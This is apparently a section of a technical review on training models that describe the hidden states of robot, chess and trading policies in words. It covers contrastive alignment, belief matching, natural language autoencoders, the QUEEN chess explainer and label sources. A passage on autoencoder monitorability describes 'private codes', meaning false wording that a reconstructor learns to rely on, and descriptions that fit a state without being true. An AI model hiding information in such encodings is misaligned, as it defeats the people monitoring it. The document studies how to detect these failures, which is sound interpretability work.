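#### Removing similar texts

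Another fix is to avoid treating a text as wrong when it is too similar to the right one. *VisionTrap* (Moon, Woo and colleagues, 2024) aligns text with the internal vectors of a network that predicts where cars and pedestrians will go. It treats a description as wrong only if its cosine similarity to the right one is below 0.8, and it uses the least similar of these. *RzenEmbed* (2025), a method for searching text and images, leaves a text out of the loss if its similarity to the right answer exceeds a set threshold.

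This approach can also discard the most useful comparisons. "The gripper is touching the bowl" and "The gripper is not touching the bowl" differ by one word, so their vectors may be very similar. In the caption collections that Liu and colleagues studied, even two random captions had an average similarity of 0.84–0.88. With their text encoder, which differs from the one in *VisionTrap*, a threshold of 0.8 would remove most of the wrong captions.

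Their method does the opposite and makes similar texts count for more. For a wrong description j of state i, it changes the score to

s′ᵢⱼ = k ( cos(hᵢ, dⱼ) + γ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) )

Each cosine compares the encoders' vectors, k is a scaling factor and γ is 0.5. If k is 10 and the "gently" and "abruptly" sentences have a similarity of 0.9, the wrong sentence gains 4.5 points. Even after training has reduced its original score to 0, the loss is about 0.5 instead of 0.013, so the encoder continues to learn the distinction. On one collection of photographs, the full method found the right image for 88.3% of captions, compared with 84.7% for the best earlier method. But if the similar text is a paraphrase, the method penalizes a correct description most heavily.

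Text similarity alone cannot separate paraphrases from descriptions that differ in one important word, but a simulator's list of facts for each state can. Two descriptions based on the same facts should both count as correct, and a description that differs in one fact is a useful negative example. The states just before and after a grasp naturally provide pairs that differ in this way.

Contrastive training can use graded targets instead of treating each match as simply right or wrong. *SALA* (2026) uses the similarity between descriptions to set how close the vectors of human and robot movements should be. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the distance between a robot's joint readings instead of text. Readings that include speed would distinguish a gentle movement from an abrupt one, but they do not provide words to describe the difference.

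### Contrastive work on policies

Recent projects mostly use alignment with text to improve a policy or score its behaviour, not to describe the states of a frozen policy. *SCRIPT* (2026) trains a contrastive model on sequences of 358 physical measurements of a simulated humanoid and uses it to score how well a movement fits its instruction. Replacing these measurements with h would make this model a retrieval translator. *TeNet* (2026) aligns task descriptions with trajectories so that another network can generate a policy from the text alone.

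*Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) compared a single global alignment between language and behaviour with a more fine-grained one in tests on reaching, pushing and opening doors. The fine-grained alignment better preserved differences between the specified targets and movements. This favours training a translator by matching phrases to short stretches of an episode.

*Language-Forcing* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) aligns text with the features that a humanoid's policy uses to predict future camera images. For each moment, a vision-language model compared the current image with one from 0.96 seconds later and described the robot's progress and what would probably happen next. Training then pulled the average of the policy's features towards the description's vector, using cosine similarity without mismatched descriptions as negative examples. Success on seven simulated tasks rose from 68.4% to 79.2%.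 Success was 16 points lower when descriptions were shuffled between episodes of the same task than when they matched, so the benefit came from more than naming the task.

This method trains a policy and would not provide a translator for an existing one. The policy doesn't use the features for future images to choose its actions, so it can act without computing them. Even a correct description of those features could therefore reveal little about why the robot moved.

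A cosine loss without wrong descriptions can also be low when the state encoder has missed a detail. If the vectors for the "gently" and "abruptly" sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.95, an encoder that always outputs their midpoint has a loss of only 0.013. Including wrong descriptions in the batch would at least reveal that the encoder doesn't distinguish the two.

### Phrases that lead to the same belief

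*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) presents a way to translate vectors without pairing any of them with text. The researchers studied policies that cooperate by sending each other messages of 64 numbers. The policies developed this code during training, so no dictionary existed for it. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. The researchers also had people play the game while exchanging written messages.

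No vector came with a phrase, but vectors and phrases both occurred in situations that the game describes in the same way, for example by the position of the sender's car. A message therefore has a meaning that a program can calculate, namely what it reveals about the sender's situation. Let x be the sender's situation and y the listener's. After a message z, a listener who reasons perfectly believes

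β(z, y) = p(x | z, y) ∝ p(z | x) · p(x, y)

The quality of a phrase w as a translation of z is the average difference between the beliefs they produce, taken over the situations in which z is likely to occur:

q(z, w) = E[ KL( β(z, y) ‖ β(w, y) ) ]

The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

Suppose a bowl is equally likely to be on the left or on the right, and a policy sends a certain vector in 90% of the left cases and 10% of the right cases. People say "on the table" 70% of the time, wherever the bowl is. They say "on the left" in 30% of the left cases and, by mistake, in 3% of the right cases. A listener who receives the vector would believe with probability 0.90 that the bowl is on the left.

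| Phrase | Belief that the bowl is on the left | q | How often people use it where the vector occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on the table" | 0.50 | 0.37 | 70% |
| "on the left" | 0.91 | 0.0005 | 27% |

A translator that outputs the phrase people most often use in the same situations would output "on the table", whereas belief matching outputs "on the left". Belief matching reduces omission because its translations can include facts that people mention only occasionally.

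Andreas and colleagues also prove that a good translation can lower a listener's reward only slightly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and q is at most D, a listener who acts optimally loses at most √(2D) of average reward through translation. For "on the left", this limit is about 0.03.

They decided against choosing phrases by the actions those phrases lead to. In one example, a listener must pull one of two levers according to a shape's size. The available phrases describe only whether the shape has few or many sides, and calling a hexagon "few" is the only way to get the listener to pull the right lever. This translation helps the listener act but gives it a false belief about the shape. An explanation rewarded only for helping a reader predict a policy's next action could mislead in the same way.

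#### How well it worked

Paid workers played almost 400 driving games and exchanged more than 2,000 messages. To test the translations, the researchers trained a model of a human listener to decide which of two situations a message came from. It was right 57% of the time with belief matching, 45% when the researchers chose phrases by how often they occurred in the same situations, and 50% with random phrases. It was right 77% of the time for messages people wrote. Belief matching also beat both alternatives in simpler games about colours and pictures of birds. In every game, the translator could only choose from a fixed list of phrases.

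Replacing the message z with an internal state h would avoid the need for pairs of states and text. The developer would still need pairs of situations and text, but people could write these without watching the policy. Estimating how likely a state is in each situation would be harder, since h may have thousands of coordinates and almost never recurs exactly. This estimate was easier for the messages because they had only 64 coordinates and the researchers added noise to them during training.

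Belief matching does not prevent substitution, because it compares beliefs about the world, and a perfect listener would correct any systematic error in h. The method also misses anything not included in the situations. If they include only object positions, no phrase about the gripper being about to close can be a good match. A developer could address this by adding the policy's next command to each situation.

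### Text from which the state can be rebuilt

A natural language autoencoder trains two language models together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic to study language models. It works as follows:

1. The verbalizer receives a state h and writes a description d of less than 500 tokens.
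2. The reconstructor receives only d and outputs a vector ĥ(d).
3. Ordinary supervised training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ(d) closer to h.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions.

Both models minimise the same error:

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ(d)‖² ]

The reported metric is the share of variance explained, 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ], where h̄ is the average state. It is 0 when the output is always the average state and 1 when reconstruction is perfect.

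The main training stage needs no written descriptions, but the stage before it does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The researchers then trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on pairs of these descriptions and the studied model's states. This typically raised the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 0.6–0.8. Without the first stage, some early runs began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving.

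#### Why a chess or robot network is harder

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the studied language model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the reconstructor as another copy, cut off after the layer that h comes from. The reconstructor can already turn text into vectors of the right kind, but it has to learn to rebuild the state that the description is about, not the state that reading the description produces. The verbalizer's later layers already process vectors like h, but it still wrote nonsense at first because it had never received such a vector in place of a word.

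A copy of Lc0 takes in a chess position and outputs moves and evaluations, so it cannot read or write descriptions. A developer would have to connect separate language models to the chess network in both directions. A projector like LLAMIA's could pass the state to the verbalizer, and a new output layer would have to turn the reconstructor's vectors into Lc0's 1,024 numbers. The first training stage would have to teach these models how words relate to states, starting from almost nothing. The pairs for this stage would have to come from people, a simulator or a language model. Such pairs are easy to make when the states being described come from a language model, because a description can be based on the text that produced the state.

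As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a natural language autoencoder for a chess network, a robot policy or any other network that does not process language. The closest chess system is probably QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues trained on questions and answers, without reconstruction. Early in that training, the model learns to name the piece on a given square or list all the pieces. This part could serve as the first stage of training for a chess autoencoder.

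Existing extensions apply only to language models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) learns to convert between the states of different models so that an autoencoder made for one can be used on several others. A classifier trained on descriptions from the original model was 95% accurate on that model and 85–94% accurate on the others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were made for, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

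A VLA is an intermediate case because its backbone comes from a model of images and text. A developer could start the verbalizer and reconstructor from that original model. But robot training may have changed the states too much for this to work, especially at the positions that produce actions. The part of π0.5 that generates movements also has no text-processing version to copy.

#### What reconstruction cannot correct

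Suppose again that h always encodes the bowl 3 cm to the left of its true position, and that the first training stage used true positions. The reconstructor then learns to turn each true position into the shifted state. Since the reconstruction is already accurate, the reward does nothing to correct the text. If the policy's errors vary at random, a description of the position that h encodes produces a better reconstruction than a description of the true position, so reinforcement learning makes such descriptions more likely. Reconstruction can therefore reduce the substitution of true positions for encoded ones when the errors are random, which ordinary training on simulator labels cannot do.

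Reconstruction training does little to stop the verbalizer from inventing details that are missing from h. If h contains no information about colour, "a red bowl" and "a blue bowl" can lead to the same reconstruction. Training also penalises the verbalizer for moving far from its starting behaviour, so a habit of writing "red" can persist. In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly constant throughout training.

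Reconstruction also encourages leaving out anything that contributes little to the variance. If information about whether the gripper will close accounts for 0.1% of the variance, describing it perfectly adds at most 0.001 to the score. Yet the policy may need such information to act, as the failed reconstructions of OpenVLA's activations showed. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in compressed codes for robot movements. Codes trained only to reproduce the movements lost information that distinguishes one verb from another. When the researchers also required a frozen vision-language model to recover the instruction from the codes, policies using them succeeded 71.9% of the time, up from 42.7%.

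#### Descriptions that fit without being right

A description can be specific enough to identify its state and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to compare how well two descriptions fitted a state. The state's own description scored higher than descriptions of states from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Across 35 cases, it scored higher than copies in which one claim had become false only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The comparison with other conversations resembles an easy contrastive batch, in which getting the topic right is enough.

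Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed individual claims in the descriptions produced by another released autoencoder. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim noticeably affected them for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The 2% is a lower limit, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. Still, the score evidently depended mostly on the general topic.

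In small artificial experiments, Dingeto also found private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on, in all five standard training runs. Most of this reliance disappeared when a separately trained reconstructor processed the same descriptions.

The evidence on private codes from full-sized language models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found that paraphrasing had little effect. The risk may be greater for a robot or chess network, because only the first training stage would connect words to states. A developer could test for private codes with an independent reconstructor.

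Anthropic's researchers trust broad themes more than specific details, and trust a claim more if it appears at several neighbouring words. Such repetition would be weaker evidence for a robot arm, because neighbouring frames have almost identical states and could easily produce the same false claim.

Denamganaï suggests adding a contrastive term that rewards the autoencoder for distinguishing a true description from similar false ones. For the arm, a simulator could produce the false descriptions by changing a single fact, such as whether the gripper is touching the bowl. The term would still reward descriptions that are true of the scene, even where the policy represents something else.

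## Combining several sources in one training set

Most developers will want pairs from several sources, because each source leaves out something that another can supply. A simulator labels every step but only with facts on its list, while a language model will write about almost anything, whether or not it has evidence. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, Karvonen and colleagues got the best results from the activation oracle trained on every kind of data they had, although the more varied training sets were also larger.

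### Three kinds of text about a household robot

DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023), in *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, trained one model on text from people, a planner and a simulator. They used ALFRED, a dataset of a virtual robot doing household tasks. An automatic planner had worked out the robot's actions. The training text had three parts:

- People watched the videos and wrote one-sentence summaries, such as "throw out a chilled piece of apple".
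- A program turned the planner's output into longer narratives, in which the robot goes to the countertop, picks up the knife, slices the apple and so on.
- Another program generated 486,704 questions with answers. For questions about objects, it reran each episode in the simulator and recorded what came into view. For questions about actions and their order, it used the planner's text and people's step-by-step descriptions.

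Some questions used people's varied wording, but all the answers used the planner's plain wording. This also suits a translator, since users will phrase questions in many ways but benefit from consistent answers.

DeChant and Bauer (2022), in *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, point out that the planner's text records the robot's planned actions. Like an instruction written before the episode, it is accurate only where those actions succeed.

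The 2023 model used a small trained network to pass video frames to the language model T5. For every episode, it had to produce both summaries and answer one question of each of nine types, so it learned from all the sources at once. The table shows how often its output matched the expected text exactly. The last column gives a guessing baseline, similar to the question-only version of Das and colleagues. DeChant and colleagues trained this baseline with the same irrelevant images for every episode.

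| Output | Familiar rooms | New rooms | New rooms, irrelevant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object was there | 95.4% | 90.7% | 63.6% |
| Which of two objects was there | 99.0% | 96.6% | 63.5% |
| Whether the robot did something | 97.5% | 89.2% | 53.3% |
| What it did just before a given action | 94.8% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| What it did just after a given action | 95.9% | 81.5% | 34.9% |
| The whole narrative | 85.0% | 47.5% | 0.0% |

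The rows about actions cover questions in the planner's wording. The researchers dropped a tenth type of question, which asked whether one action came at any point before another, because the version with irrelevant images answered more than 80% of these correctly.

### Objects that appeared only in questions

DeChant and colleagues then tested whether the model could use a fact learned from one source when writing the kind of text found in another. They picked five fairly common objects at random and removed from the summary training every episode in which the robot handled them, but kept the questions about those episodes. The model still produced perfect narratives for 51.9% of episodes with these objects in familiar rooms and 30.2% in new ones, compared with none when it was trained without the questions.

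Only the questions about what happened just before or after an action had this effect. On their own they gave 56.6% and 29.9%, while all the other types together gave less than 1%. DeChant and colleagues suggest that the model represents the answers to these questions and the narratives in similar ways. Another, simpler reason may be that the model can copy the answer to an either/or question from the question itself, but has to produce a phrase like those in the narratives to answer a before-or-after question. Verbs did not transfer at all, perhaps because the dataset has so few of them.

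The accuracies are not evidence about what a policy's state contains, because this model read video frames and ALFRED's robot had no policy network. The transfer is more relevant, because a translator is also a language model with a trained connection to another kind of input. If the translator learns from simulator questions what a slipping bowl looks like in h, it may mention slipping in its summaries even though no human-written summary did. Questions that require a phrase, such as "What happened just after the fingers touched the rim?", seem more likely to produce this transfer than yes-or-no questions.

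### QUEEN's four stages of questions

QUEEN, the chess model of Bhaskar and colleagues, learned from its sources in a fixed order, starting with facts about the board. Its language model, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters and had little or no prior chess training. The first phase trained only the cross-attention blocks and the vectors for 76 new tokens that stand for the squares and pieces. These tokens were used because ordinary words like "bishop" and "knight" would have brought in meanings from outside chess.

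A program wrote and checked every answer. Each stage also repeats some questions from earlier stages, so that the model does not forget them.

| Stage | Example of a question | Repeated questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | – | 99.97% |
| Moves on the current board | Which pieces can give check? | 10% | 98.97% |
| Pieces on a later board | After the bishop moves to h4, what is on the fourth rank? | 14% | 99.97% |
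| Moves on a later board | After the pawn moves to e4, what attacks or defends d5? | 20% | 96.07% |

The four stages could run for up to 240,000 steps of 256 examples, or about 61 million examples including repeats.

### Explanations from a larger model, then from search

At this point the model could answer questions about a board but had never explained a move. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write explanations for 15,000 positions, at a cost of $652. Each explanation contained an analysis, a recommended move, the expected continuation, a few other promising moves and an evaluation. The researchers checked the recommended moves with Stockfish but did not check the prose. They kept the 8,602 explanations whose recommended move was legal and lowered the expected win rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

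Training on these explanations produced a model with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) of 1782. It wrote fluently but still recommended weak and even illegal moves. Seven rounds of the following procedure improved it:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish rates all three as mistakes, its own choice replaces the worst.
2. The model explains the three positions that these moves lead to.
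3. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake or badly misjudges its position, the program starts again from that position. It gives up after five attempts.
4. A second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position. Its prompt tells it which move to recommend and forbids it to add any chess analysis of its own.
5. A program replaces the number in the evaluation with Stockfish's.
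6. The program compares the new continuation with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. It discards the merged explanation if the new move is worse.
7. The model trains on the 150,000 to 285,000 explanations that remain.

A merged explanation draws on positions one move further ahead than the model's first attempt does. Training on it teaches the model to write immediately what it previously had to search for.

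The rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. GPT-5.6-Sol, with a higher reasoning setting than it used for the explanations, reached 2071. These ratings come from 32 games per model, so the drop in the fifth round could be chance, but the overall gain of 915 points is far too large to be.

### What supports each part of an explanation

A reader of QUEEN's output sees one continuous text, but its parts have very different support.

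| Part of the text | Where it came from | What checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Which pieces stand where | A skill learned from the program's answers | Nothing, once it appears in an explanation |
| The recommended move | GPT-5.6-Sol at first, then the model's own search | Stockfish |
| The expected continuation | The same | Stockfish, during the seven rounds |
| The number in the evaluation | GPT-5.6-Sol at first, then Stockfish | Stockfish is the source in the seven rounds |
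| Plans, motives and chess concepts | GPT-5.6-Sol's prose, then the model's own prose merged by Qwen | Nothing |

One published explanation describes Black's knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It sounds like a commentator describing an undeveloped piece, and no step in the procedure would have caught the error. When GPT-5.6-Sol graded explanations from 1 to 5, QUEEN scored 4.45 for fluency but 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, compared with 4.99 and 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues note that the model cannot learn from the search how to describe ideas it has never seen described, and that invented ideas can survive the merging.

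The checks on moves cause a different problem for building a translator, because they push QUEEN towards moves that Stockfish rates highly, whether or not the chess network would play them. In 53.8% of 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN and the network chose different moves. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't simply copy the network's choice and generate a justification for it. But it also means that QUEEN's explanations, like players' explanations, may be for moves the network wouldn't choose. A developer who wants to describe the network should keep only explanations of the network's preferred move, even when that move is a mistake.

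### Facts before reasons

QUEEN's results suggest teaching a model facts before explanations. With the four stages of questions, the model trained on GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical positions, compared with only 1.3% without the questions. When the researchers kept the questions but replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces, the model avoided a mistake in 9.7% of positions.

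This comparison shows that the questions matter, but not that they have to come first. Without them, the cross-attention blocks got only 2,100 steps of training. The researchers don't report a version trained on the same questions and explanations mixed together, which is how DeChant and colleagues used their sources. When Bauer and colleagues put most of the text-prediction data before most of the question-and-answer data, their activation oracles did not meaningfully improve.

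There is still a good reason to train on facts before explanations: a translator that starts with explanations can lower its loss a lot by learning typical phrases, without reading much from h. Learning phrases doesn't help with a question like "Is the gripper open?", so if yes and no are equally common answers, the translator has to use h. Harini and colleagues trained LLAMIA in a similar order, on the engine's preferred moves before commentary.

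Writing the facts down before summarising them can also help. When DeChant and Bauer generated summaries directly from images, 19 of 50 had no errors. When one model first wrote out the robot's actions in the planner's format and another summarised that text, 27 of 50 had no errors. Mistakes about objects became much rarer, but mistakes about places became more common.

Facts are also easier to obtain than expert labels. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model that read chess positions as text found the best move 20.6% of the time after training on 100,000 best-move examples. Adding 200,000 automatically generated questions about legal moves and resulting positions raised this to 22.6%, about the same as tripling the number of best-move examples (22.2%). Questions about how moves change the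 board helped more than questions about the board alone.

If training proceeds in stages, later stages have to include earlier material. Bauer and colleagues found that training on one task at a time made their oracles forget the others, and they recommend drawing at least 10% of each stage's data from other tasks. QUEEN's question stages do this, but its later training appears to use only explanations, so a developer should repeat the factual tests on the finished translator.

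### Naming the source of each pair

When several sources answer the same question, an untagged translator also has to guess which source it should imitate. With k for the source and u for the question, the ideal translator gives

p(d | h, u) = Σ p(k | h, u) · p(d | h, u, k)

If 10% of the training answers to "What is happening?" come from a simulator and 90% from a language model, the translator answers like the language model nine times out of ten, even though the simulator's answers are better supported. If each question starts with a tag such as "source: simulator", the translator learns to answer like the tagged source, and the user can choose which kind of answer to get.

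The best evidence on tags comes from ordinary language models. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web address in front of its text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well on average as one trained on 50% more text. Random strings in place of the addresses worked equally well, so the tag helps by grouping documents from the same source. Tags also affected the model after training. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, compared with 53.6% when it began with the address of a notoriously offensive forum.

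Training only on tagged text lowered the model's average score without tags from 55.7 to 50.3. Gao and colleagues solved this by leaving the tags out of the last 10% of training. Doing the same for a translator would bring back the guessing, and including a tag with every question is simpler. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) gives another reason to include the tag. In its experiments on artificial languages, training with tags improved results on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, and most questions to a translator are short.

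Tags may also change how much a model learns from each source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) marked useful text with random strings. In later training, their models made more use of new text with the same mark. Tagging checked labels could therefore help a translator learn more from them, but a false label with that tag would do more damage.

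Source tags work best when the sources overlap in the states they label. If the simulator labels only simulated episodes and people label only episodes from a physical robot, the translator never sees a simulator-style label for a physical state, so a request for one asks for a combination that was absent from training. If both sources label some of the same states, the tag indicates who described the state rather than where the episode happened.

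### Filtering unchecked text with checked labels

QUEEN's filter judges a whole explanation by its moves, so it keeps false statements that accompany a good move. A finer filter would check each statement. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to evaluate chess commentary. The system splits a comment into claims and then into smaller statements, such as "the queen on e4 attacks the bishop on b4". A language model checks each statement using programs that apply the rules of chess and an engine that evaluates positions. A claim passes only if all its statements are true.

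By this test, 22.0% of the checkable statements GPT-5.4 wrote were false, or 9.2% when it could use chess tools while writing. If errors were independent, an explanation with ten statements would be entirely correct 8% of the time without tools (0.78¹⁰) and 38% of the time with them. Discarding every explanation that contains an error would waste most of the data, so it is better to delete the false statements and keep the rest.

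In the bowl example, a program could check "The gripper closes on the rim" against the motor command and the simulator's list of contacts. If the command closes the gripper but the fingers touch nothing, the program would shorten the sentence to "The gripper closes".

Such a filter can make substitution worse. Suppose the policy represents the bowl 4 cm from its true position, and a language model happens to write "The gripper is over the bowl." The sentence matches h, but the simulator's facts contradict it, so the filter removes it. After many such deletions, the training set contains only descriptions that match the world. Statements about the scene should therefore be tagged as such.

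### When the fluent source sets the style

A translator can combine the wording of one source with the subject matter of another. This helped DeChant and colleagues' model include objects in its narratives that had appeared only in its training questions, but it can also spread unsupported claims. Suppose a simulator provides contact facts for simulated episodes, while a language model describes videos of the physical arm and often writes "The fingers secure the rim." Only contact data could justify that phrase, and the physical arm may have no touch sensors. The translator will still learn to use the phrase for physical states, because it is the usual way to describe a hand around a bowl.

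Tags reduce this problem but don't remove it. No simulator label answers "Why does the gripper close?", so a translator asked this with the simulator's tag has no matching training example. It may take a reason from the language model's text and state it in the simulator's plain style, as in "The gripper closes because the rim is between the fingers", which looks like a checked fact. The training set should include such questions with the answer "This source gives no reasons."

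A fluent style can also mislead the data's reviewers. Hebbar and colleagues show a chess comment that scored 4.9 out of 5 from a language model without their checking system, although two of its three main claims contained errors. Removing style from the comparison makes such errors easier to find. For example, reviewers can judge a bare list of claims before they see the full text.

The translator can also keep the sources separate in its output by filling in different fields for the scene, the next action and a possible reason, instead of writing one paragraph. It can then learn each field only from sources that could support it. The reason field will often be empty, since few pairs are supported by an experiment. QUEEN's format already separates the move, the continuation and the evaluation from the analysis, but the analysis still mixes piece positions with plans and motives.

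## Building the pairs for a trading policy

A trading policy takes in prices, trading volumes and its own holdings, and outputs orders to buy or sell. Some questions an engineer would ask about it have no recorded true answer. A simulator stores the position of a bowl, but no exchange publishes the market's regime, which is a lasting pattern in prices such as a long rise or a period of sharp swings. Analysts have to estimate the regime, and they can disagree.

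The market's next move is a poor substitute, because most of it is chance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 21 years of US share data to forecast five-day returns, and its forecasts were no better than always predicting the average. Using "the price will rise" as a label would mostly pair h with noise.

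People are not much help either. The policy in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (Yerra and Allam, 2026) receives 421 numbers a day, too many for an annotator to weigh. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) approximates a trading agent with a linear rule, which shows that the agent had learned to compare the volumes of buy and sell orders waiting in the order book. A commentator looking at a price chart would probably have attributed the same trades to a trend.

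As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a translator trained on the hidden state of a trading policy. The closest work is probably *When Price Charts Rhyme* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), which forecasts a stock's return from what followed similar price charts in the past. The researchers split their image model's internal vectors into features and named 30 of them after the charts that activated them most. Moving a chart's vector away from the "high-volatility range" feature cut the strategy's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) from 6.37 to 2.32, so the named feature affects the forecasts. But the model only forecasts returns, and a fixed rule picks the stocks. Building a translator for a trading policy therefore requires combining methods from related work, and the design below is untested.

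### A simulated market with a hidden regime

The easiest place to start is a simulated market, where a program sets the regime. In *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026) simulate a price that tends to return to a level, which jumps at random among 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At a price of 0.95, a trader should buy if the level is 1.1 and sell if it is 0.9, but the trader can't observe the level.

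One agent has a recurrent network that updates its internal state h with each new price and passes h to the network that chooses the trade. Other agents receive different information in place of h.

| What the agent receives besides the current price and its holdings | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.82 |
| A forecast of the next price | 8.69 |
| The recurrent network's state h | 15.70 |
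| Estimated probabilities of the three levels | 25.65 |
| The true level | 110.17 |

The state h evidently contains something useful that the current price lacks. Macrì and colleagues think h includes information about the level. But training shaped h only to earn rewards, so they can't say what its numbers mean, and a translator would have to do that.

### Two labels for the same state

A smaller market makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose that 60% of days are up-days in a rising regime and 40% in a falling one, that the two are equally likely at first, and that the regime never changes. After three up-days, the probability of the rising regime is

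0.5 × 0.6³ / (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 = 0.77

The simulator can label the state after these three days in two ways:

- From the true regime, the label is "The market is in the rising regime" in 77% of the runs that start this way, and "The market is in the falling regime" in the other 23%.
- From the probability an ideal observer would assign, the label is "The rising regime is 77% likely" in every run.

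The policy received the same prices in all these runs, so nothing in h can distinguish the 77% from the 23%. A state could therefore contain the probability but not the true regime.

As with the bowl in the closed drawer, training on the truth leads to the ideal observer's probabilities, which Macrì and colleagues also derive for regimes. But a translator that outputs the more likely sentence will state as fact that the market is rising and be wrong in 23% of these runs. Over all possible three-day histories, even a perfect translator would name the true regime only 65% of the time. A developer might blame the translator or the policy for errors due to chance.

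The second label can still overstate the information in a policy's state. Suppose a policy remembers only the latest day. After an up-day, its state supports a probability of 60%, regardless of the earlier days. But the labels for such states are 77%, 60% or 40%, depending on the two earlier days, and they occur 28%, 48% and 24% of the time. A single answer of "77%" would therefore imply that the policy remembers days it doesn't. The weighted average of the labels is 60%, so a developer can recover the probability the state supports by averaging the translator's possible answers.

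If regimes can change, the observer also has to account for that when updating the probability. Suppose the probability is 0.77 and the regime has a 10% chance of switching overnight. The probability falls to 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.1 = 0.72 before the market opens, and another up-day raises it to 0.79.

This calculation requires the market's exact rules. Without them, a developer can train a separate network on the true regimes and use its probabilities as labels. Macrì and colleagues did this and measured how much the network's probabilities differed from the exact ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average difference was 0.16 when the network received the last five prices, 0.07 with 20 and 0.12 with a hundred, so a longer history did not always help.

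### Regimes in real prices

For real prices, even the number of regimes is a modelling choice. Macrì and colleagues combined Intel shares and a fund of chip makers into a single price that tends to return to a long-run level. A statistical model found two such levels in about a week of data. With more than two, the model included regimes that the price could never leave, probably because there was too little data. A label should therefore mention the model, as in "Under a two-level model, the higher level is 80% likely."

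On the one test day, the agent that received these probabilities made a profit and the agent that relied on h made a loss. But the profitable agent's average gain per step was only slightly larger than its standard error, so the result is weak evidence that the two levels are a useful description.

Roy and colleagues show how regime labels can mislead researchers. A statistical model sorted days into "bull", "bear" and "sideways" using market returns, volatility and interest rates. A classifier then recovered these labels perfectly from a forecasting network's hidden states, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.00. However, the network had received some of the quantities that defined the labels, and had been trained partly to predict them. With both problems fixed, the score fell to 0.398. The same method scored 0.364 on an untrained network, and a simple classifier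 scored 0.435 using only the raw inputs.

The labels are also debatable, since the "bear" days matched official US recessions only about 57% of the time. The stricter test supported only a more modest finding, that a few internal features tracked a published index of financial stress, with correlations of up to 0.79. The network had never received this index, and the features probably tracked it because they encoded recent volatility. "Prices have swung more than usual over the last 20 days" is a safer label than "bear market" because a program can compute it from past prices without anyone having to define a regime.

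### Labels that contain the future

Anyone who labels old market data knows what happened next. In *GIFT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the second half of 2021 a "pre-tightening bull" market, which refers to the tightening of early 2022, and the second half of 2023 a "V-shaped recovery", which nobody could have known while prices were still falling. These names are harmless in the paper because they only organise the results, but as training labels they would require h to contain later events.

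Suppose a policy often sells part of its holdings, and the price falls after 52% of these sales. An annotator who knows the outcome writes "The agent sells ahead of the sell-off" for those sales and "The agent sells too early" for the rest. If h contains no information about whether the price will fall, the ideal translator gives the two sentences probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. It then outputs the more probable sentence for every sale, and an engineer concludes that the policy can foresee falls in the market.

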